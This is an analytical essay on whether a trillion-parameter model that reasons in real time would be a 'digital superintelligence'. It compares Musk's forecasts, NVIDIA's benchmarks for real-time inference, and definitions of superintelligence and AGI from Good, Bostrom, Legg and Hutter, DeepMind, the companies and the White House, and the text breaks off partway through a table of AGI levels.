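# Would a trillion-parameter AI that reasons in real time be a digital superintelligence?

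## The claim and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is the usual name for artificial intelligence that outdoes people at nearly every kind of thinking. Elon Musk calls it "digital superintelligence". He runs SpaceX, which took over xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026. The claim examined here is that a language model with about a trillion parameters would already be a digital superintelligence if it could reason fast enough to respond as events happen. The claim has no obvious author in that exact form, but its parts circulate widely. Musk has defined digital superintelligence, given a series of dates for its arrival and talked a good deal about size. The chip maker NVIDIA has advertised hardware since 2024 with the words "real-time" and "trillion-parameter" side by side.

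### What a language model is

A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple function, and passes the output to the next layer. These multipliers make up most of the network's parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts each one a little at a time to bring the network's output closer to what its developers want. A trillion-parameter model has 10^12 parameters and takes up about a terabyte if each parameter occupies one byte.

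A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that are on average somewhat shorter than a word. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model works through a very large body of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model further, for instance to follow instructions. They may use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

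Inference is the use of a trained model. Given a prompt, the model produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again to produce the next. Engineers therefore quote a model's speed in tokens per second, and a longer chain of reasoning takes more time. The parameters normally stay fixed during inference, so any new information in a conversation has to reach the model through its input text.

Researchers measure how good a model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In the prospectus for its 2026 share offering, SpaceX uses GPQA Diamond, a set of questions that experts wrote and checked, as the basis for its claim that Grok reached "frontier-level" scientific reasoning. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer questions of that kind, weaker evidence that it can run a laboratory, and weaker still that it is "smarter than any human".

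### Musk's definition and his dates

Musk defined digital superintelligence as AI "smarter than any human at anything" in a June 2025 talk at AI Startup School in San Francisco. He said it would arrive that year or, if not, "next year for sure". Y Combinator's *Join us at AI Startup School* lists him as a speaker, and a summary on Podex, a site that condenses podcasts and talks, gives the same definition and dates.

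The natural reading of the phrase is that the system does better than every person at every task. Musk plainly means more than beating every human at something, which a pocket calculator already does. This is a strict standard, because the system fails it if even one person still does better at one task. The phrase leaves open how long the system may take, how much it may cost to run, and whether bodily skill counts as being smart. Other definitions settle some of these points differently.

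Musk's earlier standard was lower. In an April 2024 interview reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024), he guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would come around the end of 2025. A system could be smarter overall than any one person but still worse than a specialist in that specialist's field, so it could meet the 2024 standard without meeting the 2025 one. In September 2025, on the *All-In* podcast, he expected AI smarter than any individual human in all respects as early as 2026, according to a summary by Longport, an investment platform. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he gave the date as the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest.

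The deadline Musk set in April 2024 has passed. So has the first half of his June 2025 forecast, while the second half, the "for sure", runs out on 31 December 2026. By Musk's own account the 2024 forecast failed, since at Davos he still spoke of the event as yet to come. The forecast date was about twenty months away in April 2024, and the outer limit was eighteen months away in June 2025 and twenty-three months away in January 2026. These aren't strictly comparable, because the first was a best guess and the other two were upper bounds, but the event has not come noticeably closer in the forecasts. Fortune (2026), reporting on the Davos visit, observed that Tesla's Optimus robots also kept falling behind schedule. A date from Musk should therefore carry little weight as evidence that superintelligence is near, though none of this shows that it is far away.

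### Grok 5 and the appeal to size

The forecasts above don't mention parameters, but Musk has given a parameter count for Grok 5, the next major model in the Grok series. In November 2025 he told the investor Ron Baron that it would have six trillion parameters, compared with three trillion for the model under Grok 3 and Grok 4. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported this figure and his estimate of a 10 per cent chance that Grok 5 would reach human-level intelligence, or AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks). He also promised higher "intelligence density", by which he seems to have meant more capability for each parameter, so even by his account the number of parameters is only part of what matters.

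Musk's statements about Grok 5 have varied in confidence. In October 2025, a month before the 10 per cent estimate, he said that it "will be indistinguishable from AGI". The software company MindStudio points out that this is a claim about whether people could tell the difference, which is easier to satisfy than a claim about what the system can do. Later, when Grok 4.3 was in beta, someone asked him whether a coming model would achieve AGI, and he replied "Grok 5". BestHub, a technology site, notes that xAI gave no new evidence for moving from a probability to a flat assertion, apart from the scale of the project. Both accounts are second-hand. They agree that Musk's confidence rose without a published result to explain it.

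If Musk's 10 per cent estimate is taken seriously, it is hard to cite him in support of the claim. The estimate implies a 90 per cent chance that a model six times the size in question would fall short of AGI, which is normally considered easier to reach than superintelligence. It also seems inconsistent with his forecast five months earlier that superintelligence would certainly arrive by the end of 2026. He may have thought that another company would get there first, or that something besides size would make the difference, and either would reconcile the two.

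Grok 5 had apparently not come out by the end of November 2026. On 10 November Musk wrote on X that an intermediate version, Grok 4.8, had finished pretraining and was "not yet incredible". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that he ranked it below Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had introduced in September, and predicted that Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5" in two or three months, which would be January or February 2027. Musk's target for Grok 5 had also changed, from AGI to beating a competitor's product. Two weeks later, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) cited a *New York Times* story that in August he had renamed a chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", and had shown staff data on how far their AI trailed its competitors.

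Musk's figures for the sizes of the earlier Grok models seem to conflict. He told Baron that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have three trillion parameters, but in 2026 he put Grok 4.2 at half a trillion. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) also gives half a trillion for "v8-small", the model then answering Grok's users on X, and quotes Musk's post that Grok 4.5 rests on a new model of 1.5 trillion. All these figures could be true if xAI replaced a large model with a much smaller one, as developers sometimes do to reduce running costs, and then began to increase the size again. Alternatively, the figures may be counts of different things. Without technical documentation, there is no good way to tell which explanation is right, so it seems best to treat every Grok size as a statement by Musk.

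On either set of numbers, though, xAI has had a model with more than a trillion parameters since mid-2026 at the latest, and Musk has not called it a superintelligence. He wrote that early tests put Grok 4.5 close to Anthropic's Opus, perhaps ahead. When Grok 4 launched in July 2025, he said that model, which had three trillion parameters by his own figure, was "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously" (Fortune, 2025). That claim doesn't cover every graduate student, or professors and others at the top of a field, so it falls short of the standard he had set out a month earlier.

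### Two meanings of "real-time"

The other half of the claim comes more from hardware marketing. On 18 March 2024, NVIDIA (2024) announced Blackwell, a new generation of its AI chips, promising that customers could run "real-time generative AI on trillion-parameter large language models" at up to 25 times less cost and energy than before. NVIDIA uses the slogan for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 graphics processors and 36 general-purpose ones. According to NVIDIA's product page, the rack acts as a single giant processor and runs such models 30 times faster.

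The slogan refers to a real engineering problem. A model of this size is too big to fit comfortably on one chip, so engineers spread it over many, and the chips have to exchange intermediate results for every token they produce. Slow links between them delay the response. NVIDIA gives each processor in the rack a link of 1.8 terabytes per second, 14 times the bandwidth of PCIe Gen5, the standard connection inside a server.

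What counts as real time is in a footnote to the datasheet. NVIDIA (2026) sets it at 50 milliseconds from one token to the next, with the first token after five seconds, for a prompt of 32,768 tokens and an answer of 1,024. This works out at 20 tokens per second, comfortably faster than most people read. The whole answer takes about 56 seconds. So the standard describes a reader who doesn't have to wait for the text, which is a sensible thing for a chatbot to aim at. It is not a standard for reasoning. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before it answers would, at the same rate, keep its user waiting for more than eight minutes. (The 30-fold gain is also a projection, measured against NVIDIA's own previous generation over a slower network.)

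NVIDIA did not present these machines as a route to superintelligence either. On its developer blog, the company's reasons for wanting trillion-parameter models are translation, question answering, longer conversations and applications that combine text with images and speech.

SpaceX mostly uses "real-time" in a different sense, to describe how fresh information is. SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), a bundle of marketing material for its share offering, lists a "truth-seeking AI model enhanced by real-time data" among the reasons to invest. The data are posts on X, which SpaceX owns and which carries about 350 million posts a day. A few pages earlier, the prospectus uses the word to mean speed when it describes how the freight company Flexport uses Grok for "real-time localization", translating messages between importers and truckers as they write.

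A system can have live data without reasoning quickly, or the reverse. A slow model with access to this morning's posts might take ten minutes to work out what they imply, while a fast model without that access has parameters that reflect the world only up to the end of its training data. Live data help a model answer questions about today but don't directly improve its reasoning. The claim about superintelligence depends on "real time" meaning speed, in a stricter sense than NVIDIA's: the reasoning must finish before the situation it is about has changed. How fast that is depends on the situation, since eight minutes is quick for a question about a contract but too slow for a car that has to brake.

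### Three premises

The claim depends on three premises all being true: that a trillion parameters give a language model general capability, that fast reasoning provides whatever capabilities size does not, and that the result meets the definition of superintelligence.

SpaceX has come close to asserting the first premise in its registration statement, a document with legal consequences. It says there that the next generation of Grok will scale to "multiple trillions of parameters", which it calls a "step change" in reasoning and overall intelligence (quoted in *xAI burned $6.4B last year*, 2026). This is a company's expectation about its own unreleased product, in a filing meant to raise money partly for more computing power, so it's better evidence of what SpaceX wants investors to believe than of what size does. If the premise means that a trillion parameters is enough by itself, it can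 be refuted by looking at what existing models of that size or larger do. If it means only that larger models tend to be more capable, it describes a trend in which a trillion is not a special threshold.

The second premise asks for both reasoning and speed, which are in tension. Reasoning helps a model by letting it write out intermediate steps, and every step takes time. A larger model is also generally slower, since it needs more computation for each token. The trade magazine R&D World estimates that a six-trillion-parameter model would cost three to five times as much per token as models of the GPT-4 class, even with a design that uses only part of the network at once. Better hardware can offset some of this, but a bigger model, longer reasoning and a faster answer all need more of the same limited computing power. Whether a system can combine all three and still solve hard problems in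 real time has to be measured.

The third premise depends almost entirely on how many things an AI must do better than humans. In late November 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that his company's new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". That is much closer to the claim than anything Musk has said about a released Grok, and it may well be right, but "some domains" is far short of "anything". In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the remark, judges that the model solves extremely hard problems but then struggles to work out what its user wanted, which plenty of people do better. If he is right, this weakness alone rules the model out under Musk's definition, though it might qualify under one that required superiority only in most fields, or in the ones that matter most for science.

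## Definitions of superintelligence, 1965 to 2026

Musk's standard, "smarter than any human at anything", is one of about a dozen definitions of superintelligence in use. They differ in whom the system must beat, at how many things and by how much, so a model can meet one and fall far short of another. The early definitions come from researchers thinking about a distant future. Most of the recent ones come from companies, campaigners and a government, and it helps to know what purpose each had in using the word.

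### Good and Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By this definition, the machine must outperform even the cleverest individual in every intellectual activity by a wide margin, but Good doesn't give a way to tell how wide the margin must be.

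Good used this definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion." Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The argument depends only on the ability to design machines. A machine that far surpassed every engineer at designing AI but was bad at poetry would fail Good's definition, yet it could start the same process. So failing a broad definition is not a good reason to think that a system can't have the effects people associate with superintelligence.

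In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that is "much smarter" than even the most capable people in "practically every field". He counts social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among the fields. The word "practically" allows a few exceptions, so a system could qualify despite being poor at judging wine, but not if it had poor social skills. Bostrom leaves open whether the system is conscious and what it is made of. It could be one computer, a network of them, or cultured brain tissue.

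Bostrom does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, although they do things that no individual can, because they aren't intellects and because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". So response speed matters in this definition, as part of being good at the things that people do quickly. A system that took a month over each reply would have the same problem, however good the replies were.

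In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he distinguished three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter on these forms, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and people can improve it by adding more of them or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do tasks that other animals can't.

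The forms suit different work. The guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet: a person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Collective intelligence does best on work that divides into parts. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually build the others, so that they differ in what they can do directly but not in what they can bring about. The claim about a fast trillion-parameter model sounds most like the speed form. That form starts from something that can already do what a human mind does, however, and the claim would have to establish this separately. (Whether speed could then be enough is a question for the section on reasoning.)

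People disagree about how much a collective gains from size. One reader of the guide claimed to have found that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The figure comes from a forum comment, not a published study, so it deserves little weight. But the dispute matters for any definition that uses a large organisation as its standard, because if organisations add little to what their best members can do, outperforming one is not much harder than outperforming its best member.

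### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would work for any system at all, without people as the yardstick. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

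Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score. The agent is π, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that returns an observation and a reward after each action. A chess game, a maze or a job can be an environment, provided that a computer could calculate the probabilities of its responses. The goal has no separate symbol because the rewards determine it.

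V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments where the total reward can't exceed 1. Σ means adding up over all these environments, of which there are infinitely many.

The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight given to each environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight halves with every extra bit, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long gets about one in a million.

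Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because equal weights cannot be spread over an infinite set of environments. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that using the razor well is part of intelligence.

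To see how the weights work, suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with a 3-bit description and a complex one with a 10-bit description. A specialist that earns 0.9 in the complex environment and 0.1 in the simple one scores 0.9/1,024 + 0.1/8, or about 0.013. A generalist that earns nothing in the complex environment and 0.5 in the simple one scores 0.0625, nearly five times as high. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would likewise score very low, below a crude learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

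AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment it might be in, updates their probabilities as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. By construction, no agent has a higher Υ, and Legg and Hutter call it a "super intelligent agent". They don't specify a lower score at which superintelligence begins. They also don't know where people would fall on the scale, and suggest that humans might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised to handle input from the human senses.

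Nobody can calculate Υ exactly because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. Any program that describes the environment gives an upper limit on K, but confirming that it is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running when they are checked, and there is no general method for telling whether a running program will ever stop.

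Legg and Hutter accept this drawback and defend it by comparison with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of tests, anyone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passes them. They argue that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and then look for better tests of it. The point also applies to AI benchmarks, since a developer can train a model towards any fixed set of questions. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a practical version of the measure, which runs an agent through a finite sample of environments.

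The weighting is more controversial than the incomputability. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In the toy case, weighting the two environments equally would reverse the ranking, with the specialist averaging 0.5 and the generalist 0.25. Accepting Υ as the measure of intelligence requires believing that simple environments matter more, and it's not obvious that the environments people care about are the simple ones.

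Legg and Hutter's formula does not include speed. The agent and the environment take turns, so an agent that thinks for a year before each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a millisecond. The formula does not include the number of parameters either, because Legg and Hutter place no limits on the agent's internal workings.

### Campaigners and companies

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which describes the goal of AI companies as building AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, signed it.

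The phrase "all humans" could mean each human individually, which makes the standard close to Bostrom's, or everyone working together, which makes it the highest standard in this section apart from the theoretical ideals. The first reading seems more natural, but under the second, a developer could build considerably more capable AI before a ban applied.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025. In it, he promises everyone an AI that helps them pursue their own goals, but he does not say how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligence. "Personal" describes who would control the system and for what purpose, and is compatible with almost any level of ability. On an earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg defined superintelligence for investors as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. This definition is as broad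 as Musk's, but Zuckerberg did not specify which humans the AI must surpass.

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, defined "humanist superintelligence" as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people, within limits and without a high degree of autonomy. He expected such systems to be built for particular problems and often for particular fields. One of his examples is a medical superintelligence that diagnoses the whole range of conditions at expert level. Under nearly every other definition, this would be a narrow system, however good it was. Suleyman's definition also requires control, so an uncontrolled system would not qualify no matter how capable it was. That makes sense for a company describing what it intends to build, but the older definitions kept the question of how capable a system is separate from whether people can direct it.

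### Google DeepMind's large organisations

Nineteen years later, Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). It defines AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are not ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain.

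Genewein and colleagues say an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and should do so faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. With 20,000 experts, that would be 200,000 person-years of human work, which a system ten times faster would have to beat in about a year. They compare a group of this size to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

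The definition limits the human team to 2010 technology so that the bar stays fixed. People achieve more with better tools, and if AI counts as one of those tools, they can keep pace with any system by using it. In the extreme case, the team could build an ASI and have it solve the problem, which they couldn't do with 2010 technology. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as a system that gains almost nothing when a large group of people works alongside it. They set this aside because it might raise the bar even higher and because it encourages the mistaken conclusion that people would have no further role.

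This definition is more specific about the size of the required gap than any other that uses people as the standard, but it is still hard to apply. Nobody will run a control group of 20,000 experts for ten years with 2010-era computers, so an assessor would have to judge whether the system had done better than real research fields did in a decade. This might be fairly easy in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong, and nearly impossible in a field like diplomacy.

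Genewein and colleagues also chose the high bar partly for convenience, to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives, since a single ASI might consist of millions of copies of one program working in parallel. They concede that a system that only matches human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too. Calling such a system superintelligent is therefore not an obvious mistake, though the system would fall well short of what DeepMind means by the word.

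Genewein and colleagues' definitions are informal but based on the universal intelligence score, with AIXI as the end point of the scale. They caution that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a language model's design and training procedure together, judged by how well the combination learns over a lifetime, rather than with a finished model whose parameters no longer change. By that standard, "a trillion-parameter model" is not quite the right kind of thing to score.

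Meeting the definition would not make a system all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues list limits that apply to any intelligence, including the speed of light and the energy that computation requires. One limit directly concerns real time. Physical processes take time however fast a system reasons, so if nobody can simulate an experiment accurately enough, the system has to wait for the result.

### SuperARC and flawless prediction

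In 2025, the computer scientist Hector Zenil and his colleagues proposed SuperARC, a test that comes from the same theory as universal intelligence but produces a score. It treats intelligence as the ability to find the short rule behind some data (abstraction) and use it to work out what comes next (prediction). A superintelligence would do both without error.

In the test, a model sees a sequence of digits and has to continue it or write a program that generates it. A program that just prints the sequence earns little credit, because it is as long as the data and captures no rule. For 2, 4, 6, 8, a good answer is a program that doubles a counter. Testers can generate as many new sequences as they like, at any level of complexity, so a model can't easily do well by having seen the answers in training.

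Zenil and colleagues found that the language models they tested were fragile. Newer versions brought only incremental gains, which the researchers attributed to memorisation and larger training sets. Their hybrid method, which combines neural networks with a search through short programs, did better than the language models on short binary sequences. Those models are now well out of date, so the ranking doesn't necessarily describe the systems of late 2026.

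Their own result also raises a doubt about the definition. A method that is very good at finding the rules behind short binary strings can win this test without being able to hold a conversation or plan a journey. Zenil and colleagues would answer that prediction underlies all of these abilities. The theory gives them some support, but only for an ideal predictor that can handle any data, and winning on short strings doesn't show that a method is close to that ideal. The standard of flawlessness is also odd, since no human meets it. A system could be far better than every person at finding patterns and still fail because it made an occasional mistake.

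### The US government's new name for AI

In September 2026, "superintelligence" acquired an official meaning in the United States that is almost unrelated to the definitions above. On 22 September, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his country should replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing technical term.

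A week later Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The Hindustan Times printed the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies don't have to revise older regulations or contracts, and the order doesn't change the wording of statutes.

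Section 3 of the order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that federal law already gave "artificial intelligence". According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that people set. By this definition, a program that recommends films is a super intelligence, and so is a language model, whether it has a million parameters or a trillion.

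The definition may change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose statutory language that reflects the capabilities described in its opening section. That section describes systems that amplify human ingenuity and let Americans do what was previously impossible, but it does not compare the systems with human ability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the new name as a more accurate description of what current systems can do. A definition based on the opening section would probably still lack a threshold, though the science adviser was free to suggest one.

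Officials quickly took up the term. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, used it at the UN Security Council the day after Trump's speech. The White House also applied it to America.gov, a website that answers questions about government services using Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that in early October Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of the new force.

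Companies have been slower to adopt the term. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make it mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking, and that companies might challenge it as compelled speech. It is unclear how widely the industry will adopt the term. Musk has used it at least once, correcting himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event. An American company or official who now calls a product "super intelligence" may only be using the approved word for AI. Zuckerberg used the term on a 2025 earnings call, before the order, and clearly meant something stronger.

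### The definitions compared

| Definition | Whom the system must beat | Breadth | Margin | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | The cleverest individual | All intellectual activities | "Far" | No method given |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" | No method given |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Nobody: the scale is absolute | All computable environments, simple ones weighted most | No threshold; AIXI is the maximum | Υ, which is incomputable but open to approximation |
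| Bostrom's 2014 book | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" | No method given |
| SuperARC, 2025 | Nobody: the standard is an ideal predictor | Abstraction and prediction | No errors at all | Score on generated sequences |
| Meta, 2025 | Humans, not specified further | Every way | Any | No method given |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | All humans, singly or together | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" | No method given |
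| Microsoft, 2025 | Experts in the field concerned | One field can be enough | Not fixed | Results in that field |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Virtually all tasks and domains | Reliably better, and perhaps ten times faster | Judgement, guided by the idea behind Υ |
| White House, 2026 | Nobody | Anything the law counts as AI | None | Legal classification |

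None of these definitions mentions a number of parameters. Good comes closest to discussing size when he expects the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but this is a forecast about how people will build it. Bostrom's 1998 paper uses hardware figures only to estimate when superintelligence will arrive. It gives the brain 10^11 neurons with about 5,000 synapses each, or 500 trillion synapses in total. If a parameter corresponded to a synapse, which is a crude assumption, a trillion parameters would be only 0.2% of a brain, so these figures don't support a threshold of a trillion. Genewein and colleagues mention models of trillion-parameter scale, but only when they discuss how developers might keep scaling up, well after they define ASI.

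It makes sense to leave size out of the definition, because a definition based on size would have to include an untrained trillion-parameter network, which produces gibberish. It would also miss the effect of running many copies, since a million copies of a model can do far more work than one without changing the model's parameter count. There is a better case for including speed. It is one of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence and part of DeepMind's standard, though in both cases the system must be fast at something it can already do very well.

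The choice of definition matters for a hypothetical system that beats every living mathematician at every kind of mathematical problem but can't run a project. If it were put in charge of building a school, it would lose track of the budget, misjudge the contractors and do worse than an ordinary site manager.

The system does not meet Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence because it is weak at project management. The definition's phrase "practically every field" allows exceptions, but project management does not qualify as one, since it draws on general wisdom and social skills, both of which Bostrom names. The same weakness would presumably show up in many other jobs that involve people and changing circumstances.

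It also fails DeepMind's definition because of the same lack of breadth, and its mathematics might not be good enough either. Even if it beat every individual mathematician, it would still need to solve problems that tens of thousands of them working together could not solve in ten years, and it would probably need to do so within about a year.

Legg and Hutter's definition gives a score rather than a yes or no. If the system can do nothing but mathematics, it scores low, like Deep Blue. If its mathematical skill lets it work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, it could score very high. Its trouble with contractors would barely lower that score, because the definition gives very little weight to environments that take a very long program to describe, such as a building site full of people. Testing the system on a sample of environments could suggest which case applies, but nobody could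 calculate the score itself.

Under Microsoft's definition, the system could count as a mathematical superintelligence, much as Suleyman speaks of a medical one. Its failure at the building site wouldn't count against it, because it wasn't designed for that work. It would still have to serve people and stay within limits, and no amount of mathematical ability can establish that it does.

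## Definitions of AGI and the dispute over whether it has been reached

The definitions of superintelligence leave out size, but the earliest definition of AGI nearly included it. In a 1997 article on military technology, Mark Gubrud used the term for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, co-author of the universal intelligence measure, independently coined the term in 2001 and suggested it as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel.

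Later definitions of AGI mostly stopped referring to the brain. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out that modern language models do well without learning as people do, so an AGI probably doesn't need to resemble a brain. They recommend defining AGI by what a system can do. Under that approach, a trillion parameters and fast answers may help a system become an AGI, but they aren't enough on their own.

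### Economic definitions and the Microsoft clause

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is demanding because the systems must outperform people with little supervision. Taken literally, it also covers physical work such as nursing and bricklaying. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

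They also raise two problems with using economic value as the measure. Some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. And a system produces economic value only once people deploy it, so if a law kept a capable system out of hospitals, its medical skill would not count.

Two other proposals turn the economic idea into a test. Mustafa Suleyman suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and asks whether an employer would hire an AI agent for a job without realising it was an AI. According to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), Mann would consider transformative AI to have arrived once agents could pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money involved.

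For several years a large contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on the meaning of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through OpenAI's public statements. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. The wording of OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle when that had happened. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

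Profit is hard to defend as a definition of intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. Profit makes more sense as a contract term because it is easier to check than intelligence. But Fletcher and Khan point out that it was still unclear how to decide which profits the AI had generated.

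The companies revised the arrangement twice more. OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, so less depended on the panel's decision. OpenAI would still stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods then or in 2030, whichever came first. The two companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition had not changed.

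On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the revenue share would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone. The panel apparently never had to rule. The day before the announcement, OpenAI had published a new statement of principles by its chief executive, Sam Altman, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as putting less weight on AGI than the charter had.

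The episode is a good reason to be careful with companies' statements about AGI. While the clause was in force, a declaration of AGI could have moved large sums from one company to the other. Fletcher and Khan suggest that the clause may have given both companies an incentive to delay and be vague. The panel would have addressed part of this problem, but it would still have needed a definition of AGI.

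### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wanted to replace the single threshold with a scale. They grade a system by how well it performs and by whether it is narrow or general. A general system can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
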